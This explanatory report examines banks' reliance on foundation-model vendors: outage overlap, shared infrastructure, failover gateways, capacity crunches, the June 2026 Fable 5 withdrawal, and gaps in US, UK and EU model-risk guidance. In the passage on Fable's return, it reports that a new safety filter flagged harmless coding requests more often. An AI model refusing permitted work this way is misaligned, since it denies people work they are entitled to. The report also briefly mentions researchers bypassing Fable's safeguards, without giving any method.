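Measured availability depends heavily on how partial outages are weighted. All of the Anthropic API's recorded outages were partial, and counting them as full outages would lower its availability to 99.72%. A particular customer's availability may also be quite different from the published figures, since OpenAI warns that its figures are averages over all subscription tiers, models and types of error.

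If the two APIs' outages were independent, both would be down at the same time for about 47 seconds a year. The actual overlap is probably longer, for two reasons.

Disruption has probably become more common since 2024. Ookla, a network-testing company, counts the days on which a service gets more than ten times its usual number of complaints. IEEE ComSoc's *Ookla* reports that such days rose from 6 in the first quarter of 2025 to 51 in the first quarter of 2026. ICT Business' *AI Platform Outages Surge as Adoption Grows* attributes 39 of the 51 to Claude. This count exaggerates Claude's problems because its user base was growing fast and more users send more complaints, as nocode.tech points out. ChatGPT had two such days in that quarter, but OpenAI had two of the largest single-day totals in the data.

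The other reason is timing. Chu and colleagues found strong weekly and monthly patterns in both OpenAI's and Anthropic's failures. Suppose two vendors share no equipment and are each down 0.2% of the time, but all their outages fall at random within the same 40 working hours of the week. They would be down together 4.2 times as often (168 / 40) as they would if outages could happen at any hour, and the joint outages would come when the bank most needs a model.

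### Parts that several vendors share

Failover helps much less when both vendors depend on the part that broke. Suppose each vendor is down 0.2% of the time from independent faults, and a network service that both use is down 0.05% of the time. The independent faults overlap for about two minutes a year, while the network service makes both vendors unavailable for 4.4 hours. Adding a third vendor that uses the same service would remove most of the two minutes but none of the 4.4 hours.

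On 18 November 2025, an incident at Cloudflare, which carries traffic for a large part of the web, disrupted OpenAI's services and many unrelated ones at the same time, nocode.tech reports. The month before, an outage at Amazon Web Services (AWS), the largest cloud provider, disrupted many online services. *An Empirical Study of Production Incidents in Generative AI Cloud Services* (2025) found that infrastructure was the main cause of failures in Microsoft's language-model services.

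Whether several vendors have failed together because of shared equipment is harder to establish. On the morning of 3 September 2026, ChatGPT, Claude and Grok all had outages. Walker (2026), in *Widespread AI outage underway*, noted that outages are common but that it is unusual for all three to go down at once. Xinhua's *Major U.S. AI platforms hit by near-simultaneous outages* (2026) gives the following details:

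| Service | Reported duration (Pacific Time) | Stated cause |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT and Codex | 7:43 to 8:17, then a second period of errors | A routing error, for the first period |
| Claude | Ended by 9:16 | An infrastructure issue |
| Grok | About three and a half hours for some services | An outage at a computing centre in Memphis |

SpaceXAI, which runs Grok, apologised to the "impacted compute partners" that also use the Memphis centre. Anthropic may be one of them. IDC (2026), a market research firm, suggested that a recent Anthropic business decision might reflect how much Anthropic values SpaceX's computing power. If Anthropic does use the centre, a bank that used Claude with Grok as its backup relied on the same building for some of its work, despite having two vendors. But Xinhua found no public confirmation that the outages had a common cause, and CircleID's *ChatGPT, Claude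 and Grok Suffer Overlapping Service Outages* also leaves the question open. OpenAI's routing error looks like a separate fault.

Coincidence is also more plausible than it sounds. IsDown, a service that tracks outages, counted 55 Anthropic incidents in February 2026, totaling about 282 hours. Excluding one fault that affected a single feature for over 159 hours, the total was about 123 hours, or 18% of the month if none of the incidents overlapped. Most were minor, but at that rate any OpenAI outage would have had nearly a one in five chance of starting while Anthropic had some problem of its own. The third vendor's involvement makes chance a weaker explanation.

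A second model from the same vendor is a poor backup for outages. Several Claude models, including Fable 5, Opus 5 and Opus 4.8, had elevated error rates for 2 hours and 46 minutes on 24 August 2026, according to Anthropic's *Elevated errors for multiple models* (2026). The incident affected the website, the API and Anthropic's coding tool, as the June one had. Chu and colleagues had already found that OpenAI's services were better isolated from each other's failures than Anthropic's were.

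### The gateway as a point of failure

Whether a gateway reduces a bank's downtime depends on how reliable the gateway is. Suppose two vendors are each down 0.2% of the time, or 17.5 hours a year, and their outages are independent. If the bank reaches both through a gateway that is down 0.1% of the time, it loses about 8.8 hours a year, almost all of them because of gateway outages. If the gateway is down 0.5% of the time, the bank loses about 44 hours a year, compared with 17.5 if it used one vendor and no gateway.

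Even a good gateway can make the system as a whole worse off. Suppose 400 banks are spread evenly over four such vendors, so that a typical outage stops 100 of them. If all 400 then install failover through the same hosted gateway, the one that is down 0.1% of the time, each bank's downtime halves. But all 400 now stop together for 8.8 hours a year, which would almost never have happened before. Wagner's two banks made the same tradeoff when they swapped assets.

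Gateway software that each bank runs on its own computers avoids this, since a crash at one bank's gateway does not affect the others. But every user may still install a bad or malicious update within days. Attackers reportedly compromised LiteLLM, an open-source gateway package, in March 2026. A gateway is an attractive target because it typically holds the firm's access keys for every vendor and handles the text of every request. Switching vendors does not help, because the new vendor's key is stored in the same gateway. The firm has to replace all its keys, possibly while its normal route to any model is down.

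### When everyone switches at once

Suppose three equal vendors each run at 80% of capacity. If one fails and all its customers split evenly between the other two, demand on each rises by 40 percentage points, to 120% of capacity.

If n equal vendors each run at a fraction u of their capacity and one fails, its users' switching evenly to the others raises each remaining vendor's load to u × n/(n−1). The remaining vendors stay within capacity only if u is at most (n−1)/n.

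| Number of vendors | Survivors' load if all normally run at 80% | Highest normal load that leaves enough room |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 160% | 50% |
| 3 | 120% | 67% |
| 4 | 107% | 75% |
| 5 | 100% | 80% |
| 10 | 89% | 90% |

Three vendors therefore each need to keep a third of their capacity free. At the current demand in the example, each would have to build 20% more capacity.

How much trouble this causes depends on how many customers can switch. If 30% of the failed vendor's customers have working failover, the remaining vendors' load rises to 92% and everyone who switches gets service. Above 50%, each additional firm that switches takes capacity from other customers, including those whose own vendor never failed. So a bank that tests its failover while few others have it may find that it works, but that it no longer does in a large outage some years later.

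Even if every affected customer switches, fewer requests go unanswered than if nobody does, provided the remaining vendors can refuse the excess and keep serving the rest. If each vendor has a capacity of 100 units and total demand is 240, 80 units go unserved without switching and 40 with it. If the remaining vendors fail under the load, all 240 are lost. Retries make that failure more likely. When customers retry each refused request up to twice, a vendor whose new requests equal 120% of its capacity receives a total load of about 220% of capacity.

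The problem is worse when vendors differ in size. If three vendors hold 50%, 30% and 20% of the market and all run at 80% of capacity, the smaller two can take only a quarter of the largest one's work when it fails. It is also worse when displaced customers split unevenly among the remaining vendors. If three quarters of them switch to the top-ranked model in the case of equal-sized vendors, that model's vendor sees its load rise to 140% of capacity.

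Vendors can't quickly add computing capacity during an outage. According to tianpan.co (2026), an engineer's blog, ordinary web services can start thousands of extra machines in minutes, but new AI chips take months to obtain. Members of the Bank of England's AI consortium also worried in February that concentrated computing capacity could limit firms' ability to respond to a disruption. At the consortium's June meeting, members working on concentration reported that a survey within their professional network had found few alternatives for models and computing.

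Overload from displaced users is plausible, but there is little good evidence that it has happened. The engineer's blog links several past outages to surges in demand, including one around OpenAI's launch of image generation in March 2025, though those users came for a new feature rather than to replace another vendor. People switching from Claude and Grok could have caused OpenAI's second period of errors on 3 September 2026, but nothing in Xinhua's account supports that over any other cause. The June 2026 withdrawal is a slightly better candidate for a real case.

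### The June 2026 withdrawal

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on 9 June 2026. Amazon researchers then bypassed Fable's safeguards and got it to identify software vulnerabilities and, in one case, show how to exploit one. The State of AI's *The Amazon phone call that switched off Fable 5* (2026) traces the government's reaction to a call from Amazon's chief executive to the Treasury Secretary.

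The directive reached Anthropic at 5:21pm Eastern Time on Friday 12 June. It barred all foreign nationals, inside or outside the United States, from using both models, including Anthropic's own foreign staff. Anthropic disputed the directive but said it had to disable both models for all customers (*Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5*, 2026). It later explained that it had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time (*Redeploying Fable 5*, 2026). Ten days before the directive, President Trump had signed an order setting up voluntary government vetting of advanced models (AP, *Anthropic says it has taken its latest AI models offline*, 2026).

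AWS, Microsoft's Foundry service and GitHub's coding assistant all lost Fable 5 at once, so buying the model through a different cloud did not help. According to The State of AI, sessions in progress began to fail, while new requests quietly fell back to a substitute. GitHub (2026) told its users that Opus 4.8, Sonnet 4.6, Haiku 4.5 and the other Claude models were still available. For many customers the simplest replacement was therefore an older model from the same vendor.

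The errors of 16 June came four days after the withdrawal and lasted longest on Opus 4.8, the model Anthropic already used to answer requests that Fable's safeguards blocked. An overload from displaced Fable users could have caused this pattern, but so could an ordinary fault, and Anthropic's incident report doesn't give a cause.

Other customers considered open-weight models. *Fable 5 ban* (2026) describes coding models from Cohere, Moonshot, Zhipu and others that became fallback candidates within the week, though two of the releases were already on their way before the order. Shen (2026), in *Anthropic’s AI blackout gives Zhipu GLM-5.2 a chance to shine*, saw an opportunity for Chinese vendors. 李 (2026), in *Anthropic Fable 5 的72小时后禁封，彻底引爆了开源AI？*, reports that models from DeepSeek, Xiaomi and MiniMax were among the most used on OpenRouter that month, and quotes the head of one AI company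 as hearing more in a month than in the whole previous year from firms that wanted to avoid relying on a single vendor. None of this shows how many firms left Fable for these models, and cost was already pushing customers towards them.

Little seems to have broken when Fable 5 was withdrawn. Gartner and Forrester's *Total Recall* both say this was because the model had been live for only three days and few companies had built it into their products. Withdrawing a model after a year in service would be a much harder test.

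The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and access returned on 1 July, though later through the cloud channels. Fable now had a new safety filter that flagged harmless coding requests more often, so customers could not assume that their earlier test results still applied.

The absence lasted nearly 19 days, or about 5% of a year. At its average failure rate in 2023 and 2024, the Anthropic API would take roughly 60 years to accumulate that much downtime. Technical availability figures exclude this kind of event, even though one such event can cause more downtime than all the outages they include.

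Legal shutdowns are not necessarily independent between vendors either. Sobhan (2026) reports in *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* that the government also asked OpenAI to limit its new GPT-5.6 to vetted partners. A firm that had planned to switch from one vendor's newest model to the other's could have lost access to both because of the same government. Anthropic found that GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7 could identify the same vulnerabilities as Fable had, and argued that the standard behind the order would halt nearly all new releases if applied to everyone. Anthropic had an obvious interest in saying so, but if its finding is right, the government could have used the same reasoning to remove several vendors' models in one day.

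Forrester warns that moving to a European or Chinese vendor "simply relocates risk", because those vendors are also subject to governments. It still recommends exploring them as backups. The two positions are consistent, since a backup under a different government helps as long as the two governments don't act together.

A vendor can also choose to cut off a customer. IDC describes how OpenAI pulled its models from Cursor, a coding tool with close ties to SpaceX. Cursor kept access to Claude, which limited the disruption.

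### What the remedies cost

A bank can pay a second vendor to reserve capacity. Suppose it spends $1 million a year on its main model and can reserve the same capacity elsewhere at the same price. If the main vendor is down as often as OpenAI's API was in Chu and colleagues' data, the reserve costs about $64,000 for each hour of outage it covers. Reserving only enough for the most urgent fifth of the work reduces this to about $13,000. The vendor might charge less if it could use the reserved chips for training or overnight jobs until the bank needs them. Customers of different vendors can also share one reserve, as long as those vendors don't fail at the same time.

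Staggered migration is cheaper. In the example with three vendors, the surviving vendors have room for half of the displaced work, so everyone benefits if urgent jobs move first and the rest wait. A simple version needs no coordinator, because each gateway can pick a random delay of up to an hour before it moves non-urgent work. If all the work were non-urgent, an outage of 34 minutes, like ChatGPT's first one on 3 September, would end when 57% of the displaced work had moved, and the surviving vendors' load would peak at about 103% instead of 120%. The drawback is that firms that could have switched at once have to wait. Each firm has a strong incentive to set its own delay to zero, so this probably works only if gateway makers set the delay by default or vendors enforce it. Staggering does little in an outage that lasts weeks.

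The bank can prepare for a gateway failure by keeping a direct connection to at least one vendor, with a separate key stored elsewhere. If that connection works 19 times out of 20 when needed, the 8.8 hours a year lost to the gateway fall to about 26 minutes. The bank then has to maintain and test a second route, and either duplicate the gateway's filters and logs or do without them in an emergency.

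An open-weight model on the bank's own computers protects against more kinds of failure than any rented backup. It keeps working when a vendor, a cloud region or an outside network fails, and no foreign government can switch it off. Digital Applied (2026), a consultancy, recommends keeping one running at all times as the last fallback. The bank then pays for chips that mostly sit idle and for staff to run them, and it may get a weaker model.

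The last option uses no foundation model. Suppose the bank reviews 2,000 loan agreements in an eight-hour day, and a lawyer without the model needs half an hour for each. Replacing the model would take 125 lawyers. But if only 100 of the agreements must close that day, seven lawyers are enough and the other agreements can wait.

Queuing work is practical during an outage of hours, but not one of weeks. A three-hour outage delays 750 agreements, and if the system can then run 25% faster than normal, it clears them in 12 working hours. An interruption as long as Fable's would cover 12 weekdays and delay 24,000 agreements, which would take nearly ten weeks to clear at the same rate.

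Time-critical payments cannot wait in a queue, so the bank would need fixed rules that let routine payments through and staff who still know how to approve the others by hand. It would also need a way to stop the AI without stopping the payments. Members of the Bank of England's consortium worried that a kill switch that shuts off a misbehaving system could also hold up payments across the financial system.

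## What bank guidance asks of a model swap, and what it leaves out

Long before banks used foundation models, bank regulators wrote guidance on model risk, which is the potential for harm from decisions based on a wrong or misused model. The best-known American version is SR 11-7, which the Federal Reserve issued in April 2011. The Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC) adopted very similar text in its *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management*, which applies mainly to FDIC-supervised banks with at least $1 billion in assets.

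In April 2026, the agencies replaced SR 11-7 with shorter guidance that leaves out generative AI. The old text still describes much more fully what a careful model swap at a bank would involve.

### One swap under the 2011 guidance

Suppose the bank's loan-review system flags unusual clauses and estimates each borrower's probability of default within a year. The bank wants to replace vendor A's model with vendor B's.

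The default estimate affects whether the guidance applies, because the guidance defines a model as a method that turns input data into quantitative estimates. The inputs can be text or expert opinion. A system that only marked clauses would arguably fall outside the definition, although a footnote recommends a "rigorous control process" for such systems too.

The bank should first get evidence from vendor B on how the product works, what it is for, how it performed in tests and where it is likely to fail. It should also find out what data the model was trained on and whether they resemble the bank's own loans. The bank probably can't make that comparison, because foundation model vendors rarely disclose their training data.

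To account for vendors' secrecy, the guidance tells banks to rely more on benchmarking, which compares the model with another one, and on sensitivity analysis, which makes small changes to the inputs. For example, a bank could reorder a contract's schedules. If the estimated chance of default jumps from 3% to 9%, the model is unstable.

In practice, many firms seem to rely on what vendors tell them. Wraight (2026), in *Third-party AI reaches 53% of high-materiality systems at UK financial firms*, reports that 81% of respondents to the Bank of England's latest survey with the FCA relied on vendors' assurances and contracts for AI systems from outside suppliers. Only 24% reported deep knowledge of those systems, compared with 77% for systems they had built themselves.

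The guidance next calls for a bank to validate a material change before using it, and the validators should generally have no stake in the result. A swap surely counts as a material change, since it replaces the part of the system that produces the estimates. A vendor's unannounced update might count too, but the bank can't validate a change it doesn't know about.

A fallback model needs its own validation, which adds a lot of work. If a bank uses AI for 40 jobs and has a main model and two fallbacks for each, it has 120 combinations of job and model to validate. If every vendor releases a new version three times a year, that becomes 360 validations a year. The guidance lets banks match the rigour of validation to the risk, so many of these validations could be brief.

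The bank should also run the old and new models on the same loans and compare their predictions with what happens to the borrowers, a test the guidance calls parallel outcomes analysis. If the new model does no better than the old one, it probably needs more work before the bank switches to it. That standard makes sense for a bank improving its own model, but it is too strict for a fallback, which only has to be good enough.

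Settling the question with real outcomes can take a long time. Suppose the bank runs both models on 10,000 loans, and 200 borrowers default within a year. Vendor A's model marked 140 of them as high risk and vendor B's marked 150, with about the same number of false alarms. B caught 40 defaulters that A missed, and A caught 30 that B missed. If the models were equally good, a gap of ten or more defaulters would still occur by chance about 28% of the time. By the end of the year, both vendors may well have released newer models.

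The guidance partly deals with this by recommending "early warning" measures that start soon after a model goes into use. For loans, these could include missed payments in the first three months. The bank should also track how often its staff override the model. If credit officers overrode 4% of the old model's estimates but override 10% of the new one's, the new model may be worse, or the officers may have been used to the old one.

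### Why a close match can mislead

A bank that has to evaluate a new model before it can see which loans default might use the old model as a benchmark. The guidance treats a close match between the two as evidence in the new model's favour, but warns that it can give the bank "a false degree of comfort".

Suppose the old and new models answer a yes-or-no question about each of 10,000 clauses and agree on 9,800 of them. The old model is wrong on 500. The new model can correct an error only where its answer differs from the old model's, so it corrects at most 200 of those errors and repeats at least 300. It could make anywhere from 300 to 700 errors in total, depending on which model was right in the 200 disagreements.

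The warning applies especially to foundation models, because models from different vendors share many errors. When the models agree, a bank can check whether they are right only by comparing their answers with clauses labelled by people or with the borrowers' later behaviour.

### When the vendor's model disappears

The last step is to plan for losing the new model. Under the 2011 guidance, banks should have contingency plans in case a vendor's model is no longer available or the vendor can't support it. They should also keep as much knowledge as possible in-house, in case the contract ends or the vendor goes out of business. Users lost access to Claude Fable 5 when it was withdrawn in June 2026, although its vendor stayed in business.

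An emergency swap leaves little time for validation, but the guidance also lets risk-control staff grant temporary exceptions, with a deadline for finishing the validation and limits on how the bank uses the model in the meantime. For example, the bank might let an unvalidated fallback model review small loans but require a credit officer to review all large ones.

Regression tests of safety properties would fit into the validation step, though the 2011 guidance doesn't cover refusals or hidden commands because it was written with statistical models in mind. A bank that followed the guidance closely and added these tests would be much better prepared for a swap than one that checked only the connection and an average score.

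### What the 2026 guidance keeps and drops

On 17 April 2026, the Federal Reserve, the FDIC and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, replaced SR 11-7 with SR 26-2. The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026) differs from the old text on nearly every step of the swap:

| | 2011 guidance | 2026 guidance |
|---|---|---|
| Generative AI | Covered if it produces quantitative estimates | Excluded |
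| Evidence about a vendor's model | Bank should require design information, test results and limitations | Sound practice includes understanding the design, data and performance |
| Validation | Before first use and after material changes, with a review at least once a year | Generally before first use; later timing depends on the model and the changes |
| Old and new models compared with real outcomes | Recommended | Not mentioned |
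| Warning about close matches with a benchmark | Included | Not mentioned |
| Contingency plan for losing a vendor's model | Recommended | Not mentioned |
| Risk from common assumptions, data or methods | Included | Included |

A footnote excludes generative and agentic AI on the grounds that they are "novel and rapidly evolving". (Agentic AI takes actions, such as sending a payment, as well as producing answers.) Banks should use their own risk management practices to decide what controls such systems need. So if the loan-review system runs on a foundation model, it now falls outside the guidance even when it produces a default probability. A conventional statistical model doing the same job would still be covered.

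The new guidance isn't enforceable. Supervisors won't criticize a bank for not following it, but they can still act if poor management of model risk leads to a violation of law or an unsafe practice.

The agencies kept the passage on aggregate risk almost unchanged. It covers dependencies between models, reliance on common assumptions, data or methods, and anything else that could harm several models' results at once. The footnote excludes foundation models. If it didn't, the passage would give a bank good reason to ask whether its main model and fallback learned from the same teacher model. Even then, the passage would cover only the models within one bank.

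The new guidance is also aimed mostly at banks with more than $30 billion in assets. That threshold makes sense if the concern is a single bank failing, but less so for a failure that many banks share. For example, 100 banks with $20 billion each hold $2 trillion in total, and if they all bought the same loan-review product, a fault in it could matter as much as a fault at a very large bank.

The agencies promised a public request for information on AI, which could have started to fill the gap, but they do not seem to have issued it by early December 2026. In *AGs warn Congress that AI threatens the financial system*, Pape (2026) writes that the federal agencies spent the year excluding agentic AI from their guidance, while state attorneys general want Congress to move in the opposite direction.

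### The OCC's framework for examiners

The OCC has since taken a partial step on its own. On 4 November it published *Super Intelligence* (2026), a framework to help its examiners assess how banks use AI. The title follows a recent executive order, and "super intelligence" here covers everything regulators previously called AI, including fairly simple systems.

*OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026), a summary by the law firm Morrison Foerster, describes a framework with 16 components, including vendor risk, testing and operational resilience. Several are relevant to a model swap. A bank may reassess a use of AI after a material change, and may revisit its privacy controls when the model or provider changes. For its more consequential systems, it may document and test how it would contain a failure, keep working and recover. Internal reports may include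 concentrations as well as incidents.

According to Newsroom America's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Examiners' Review of Super Intelligence Use* (2026), the framework sets no expectations for banks, and the OCC does not expect them to assess themselves against it. Bank staff will probably read it anyway, since it shows what an examiner might ask about.

The framework usefully classifies AI by what could go wrong rather than by how advanced it is. In the OCC's example, a simple rules-based agent that can start payments may be riskier than a sophisticated model that only helps staff write drafts. By this standard, swapping the model in the loan-review system deserves more testing if the system can approve loans than if it only writes notes for a lawyer.

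But the framework does little about failures common to many banks. Under it, examiners should not treat AI as a separate category of risk, and the text disclaims "any requirement to aggregate SI risk" across a bank's own AI systems. If a bank doesn't have to add up that risk, its examiner will have less information to combine with that of other banks.

State regulators supervise about 79% of US banks. Pape (2026), in *State bank examiners get a playbook for inspecting AI*, reports that their umbrella group has also published questions, documents and risk tiers that examiners may use. If many states ask the same questions, someone could in principle combine the answers.

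### Britain's broader principles

British guidance does not exclude generative AI. The Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), the part of the Bank of England that supervises banks, introduced its model-risk principles in 2023. They apply to any technology and deliberately include factors relevant to AI, according to Crowdfund Insider's *Bank of England and PRA Set Out Roadmap for Responsible AI Adoption* (2026). The PRA planned to refine them further in 2026.

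Including generative AI has not made the principles easy to apply to it. In the British survey, 54% of respondents had difficulty applying model-risk principles to vendors' models, the most common governance problem, according to Wraight. Another 49% picked the oversight of systems that third parties supply or heavily influence. (Firms could choose more than one problem.)

In June, members of the Bank of England's AI Consortium said that firms often classify generative AI as high risk under the principles, which makes it hard to adjust the controls to the use, according to the Bank's minutes. A bank could apply nearly the same controls to a tool that summarises meetings as to one that reviews loans. The members suggested that mitigating factors, such as clear limits on what a system can do, could lower its classification.

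### Thirty sound plans that fail together

Even if every bank followed the 2011 guidance perfectly, their fallback plans could fail together. Suppose 30 banks rent their main models from vendors A, B and C, with ten banks using each vendor. Every bank validates a fallback. Vendor C's model does best in most of the tests, so the 20 banks that use A or B choose it, and the ten that use C choose A.

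An examiner who visited any one of these banks would find a good plan. But if A goes down, 20 banks will depend on C, and if B also goes down, all 30 will. A fault in C's model that would normally affect 10 banks could then affect all 30.

The banks' own tests may not reveal such a fault. Suppose C's model badly underestimates the risk of loans with one type of guarantee, which appears in one agreement in 1,000. The 20 banks each test the model on 500 of their own agreements. On average:

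- about 12 banks will see no example of the fault
- about six will see one
- about two will see more than one

A bank that accepts an error rate of 5% expects around 25 errors in its test, so one more wrong answer about a guarantee will not stand out. But the 20 banks together have about ten examples of the same mistake. Anyone who could compare their files would have a good chance of spotting the pattern, but neither the 2011 nor the 2026 guidance makes anyone responsible for comparing them.

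The banks can't easily solve this by themselves. Their test files contain confidential client information, and few would want competitors to know their fallback plans. A bank could choose B over C just to be different, but it would get a less accurate fallback, and other banks would receive much of the benefit.

### Efforts to look across firms

The AI Consortium has come closest to describing this gap. The Bank of England recorded that, at the Consortium's October 2025 meeting, members working on contagion gave the example of many firms using the same AI model to write software and ending up with very similar programs. A flaw that the model tends to introduce could then appear in all of them, even though each firm owns and tests its own code.

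By June 2026, the contagion group wanted supervisors to check whether the wider system can observe, test and contain the behaviour of firms' AI, as well as whether each firm can use AI safely. Members thought testing for contagion could require several firms to take part at once. They favoured war games, which simulate a crisis to find weak points, over attempts to forecast particular failures. They also suggested standard reports of AI incidents and voluntary reporting of systems' outputs.

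These are proposals from a discussion group, and the minutes do not describe any test that firms have run jointly. The consortium planned a final publication for later in 2026, but it doesn't seem to have come out by early December.

Business Quarter's *Bank warns over autonomous financial AI* (2026) reports that in November the Bank's Financial Policy Committee examined how markets could react when AI agents at different institutions respond to similar information. This work resembles the Bank's simulations of herding, and it concerns trading and payments more than errors that build up unnoticed in loan files.

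Britain has moved faster on the suppliers that many firms share. Under its critical third parties regime, the Treasury can designate suppliers whose failure could threaten financial stability, and three regulators jointly oversee them. In July 2026, Claims Journal's *UK to Regulate Cloud Service Providers Microsoft, Google And Others* (2026) reported that the first four designations were the cloud businesses of Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Oracle. *Treasury designates BlackRock, Bloomberg and three more firms as critical third parties* (Wraight, 2026) reports that five more in November brought the total to nine.

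The regime should help with outages. Several designated companies host other vendors' foundation models as well as banks' own software, so a more resilient cloud could protect both a bank's main model and its fallback. But the oversight covers the suppliers' resilience, not errors in the models they host.

Banks also remain responsible for their own contingency plans, according to International Adviser's *UK watchdogs to oversee tech providers operating in UK financial services*. This is reasonable because each bank knows its own business best, but it means that 30 banks can still plan separately and rely on the same fallback.

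The European Union has a similar regime under its Digital Operational Resilience Act, which has applied since January 2025. European authorities can designate and oversee critical technology suppliers, and financial firms must keep a register of their contracts for technology services. The registers could help a supervisor see which firms depend on the same vendor, but they would not show whether two vendors' models make the same mistakes.

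Researchers at the European Central Bank (ECB) also call for better data on AI use, along with stronger oversight of critical providers. In their paper of 18 November, described in EconoTimes' *ECB finds shared AI providers pose risks to financial stability* (2026), they found that the same technology can expose institutions to common risks even when they use it for different tasks. If one bank used a model for credit scoring and another used it to detect fraud, a supervisor who compared only their credit models would miss the connection.

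These dependencies also cross borders. Andrew Bailey, the governor of the Bank of England, chairs the Financial Stability Board, which coordinates the work of financial regulators worldwide. Fitzgerald (2026), in *New AI models pose risk to global financial system*, reports that in August Bailey told the G20 that risks from frontier AI "will not respect national borders". If half of the 30 banks in the example were in Britain and half in the United States, neither country's regulators could see on their own that 20 of the 30 had chosen the same fallback.

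Supervisors are already asking individual banks more questions about AI. *Banking Watchdogs Ramp Up AI Scrutiny as Stability Fears Mount, Sources Say* (Anand, Seers and Reggiori Wilkes, 2026) reports that the Federal Reserve and two other top US regulators have been questioning banks about their use of advanced models, including whether they use Chinese technology and whether they can control increasingly autonomous systems. The Bank of England and the ECB are pressing banks to improve their recovery plans. A question about fallback models would fit into either effort, though the sources quoted do not mention one.

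### The case for light guidance

The main argument for leaving generative AI out of detailed guidance is that it changes too quickly. Tests prescribed for banks in 2024 would have missed many of the ways today's agents fail. Stanley (2026), in *Regulatory silence on generative AI isn't a license for inaction*, notes that regulators have signalled that the speed of progress makes definitive guidance impractical.

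Caution also has drawbacks. The OCC lists benefits that banks could lose by using less AI, including faster service, better fraud detection and wider access to financial services. Slow validation can even lead to more errors. Suppose a bank reviews 10,000 agreements a week, and its current model misreads 5% of them while a new one would misread 3%. If validation takes eight weeks, the current model will misread 1,600 more agreements in that time than the new one would have.

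Suppose that an immediate swap has a 5% chance of introducing a serious fault that validation would have caught. The fault would spoil another 20% of agreements for four weeks before staff noticed, or 8,000 in all. With a 5% chance of the fault, the expected loss is 400 agreements, far fewer than the 1,600 from waiting. The bank would do better to switch at once, provided that a spoiled agreement does no more harm than an ordinary error.

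If 20 such banks make the same swap in the same week, each still gains on average, but there is a 5% chance that 160,000 agreements go wrong together. Whether the speed is worth that risk depends on how much worse it is for 20 banks to have this failure at once than for one bank to have it 20 times.

Detailed guidance could also make banks more alike, as common stress tests seem to have done. If regulators published one standard test for foundation models, banks might all choose the model that scored best on it. Light guidance at least leaves them free to test in different ways.

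Some supporters of the current approach think examiners don't need new rules. Harker (2026), in *Bank examiners already have a good template for regulating AI*, argues that examiners already have tools to make sure these systems operate safely. This seems largely right for a single bank, because an examiner can ask for test results and a fallback plan without a rule that mentions foundation models. But tools for examining one bank don't combine the answers from 30 banks.

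### The critics' reply

Critics can accept that AI changes quickly and still want guidance, because regulators can update a document often, as the OCC intends to do with its framework. A request for a working contingency plan also would not go out of date when vendors released new models. The 2011 sentence on contingency plans is as relevant to foundation models as it was to the models of its time, so fast change is a weak reason for dropping it.

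Stanley argues that banks must face the risks whether or not regulators tell them how. A well-run bank will probably do so. Light guidance matters more at a bank that has a small risk team and is eager to cut costs, where staff who want a proper validation now have less official support.

Enforcement is another point of dispute. Law360's *Feds Urged To Nix Bank Examiner Limits Over AI Cyber Risks* reports that the top Democrat on the Senate Banking Committee asked federal regulators to scrap recent policies that make it harder for examiners to criticise banks, warning that they could obstruct the oversight needed to keep up with AI risks. The senator's concern was mainly cybersecurity, but the same policies could make it harder for an examiner to criticise a bank whose fallback had never worked in a test.

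In Britain, Parliament's Treasury Committee accused the Bank of England of a "wait and see" approach to AI. Breeden rejected that description in the letter of 1 April. The Bank has done more than wait. It has run surveys, set up the consortium and begun simulations, but it has not yet published a measurement of how far British banks' models fail on the same cases.

Much of this debate is about how strictly regulators should treat each bank. Measuring failures that banks share is a separate matter. A regulator could let banks choose and validate their models as they like and still collect enough information to see whether those choices had made the system fragile.

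### What a supervisor would need to collect

A supervisor who wanted to find out whether banks' fallbacks would fail together would need data that banks mostly have or could easily produce:

| What to collect | What it would help to show |
|---|---|
| Main model and fallback for each important use, with exact versions | How many banks would move to the same model |
| Base model, cloud host and gateway behind each one | Hidden links between plans that look separate |
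| Each system's answers to a common set of test cases | How often many banks would be wrong together |
| Reserved capacity, and how soon work would move | Whether the remaining vendors could cope |
| Dates of model swaps and vendors' updates | Whether banks change models at the same time |
| Incidents, staff overrides and loan outcomes | Faults that the tests missed |

The banks' answers to common test cases would be the most valuable item, because average scores can't show whether the banks make the same errors. If 30 banks ran their fallback models on the same 2,000 loan agreements and each misread 5%, one or two banks might misread a typical agreement, or all 30 might misread the same 100.

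The banks would need to run their complete systems, since instructions and filters also affect the results. If the supervisor tested only the vendors' models, it would miss mistakes that many banks share because they use the same popular set of instructions. It would also miss safeguards, such as a filter that catches an error common to every model.

This wouldn't require much computing. With a main model and one fallback at each bank, the exercise would produce 120,000 answers, about the number of agreements the example bank reviews in 12 weeks. The expensive part would be writing the agreements and having lawyers settle on the right answers. The supervisor could use invented borrowers to protect clients' privacy, and could change some cases each time so that banks didn't prepare for one fixed test.

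It would also have to be careful with the results, because if it announced that one model had the fewest errors in common with the others, many banks might adopt that model as their fallback and make it the new shared weakness. It could instead tell each bank privately how many others rely on the same fallback, and which types of agreement most of them got wrong. Each bank could then decide whether to change models, add a human check or reserve more capacity.

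A first attempt could be small. Wraight reports that firms in the British survey rated about 7% of their AI systems as highly material, and that the ten firms with the most systems had 43% of all systems. A regulator could begin with the highly material systems at those ten firms. It would probably also want to add the largest payment firms and lenders, because the firms with the most AI systems may not be the ones whose failure would do the most harm.
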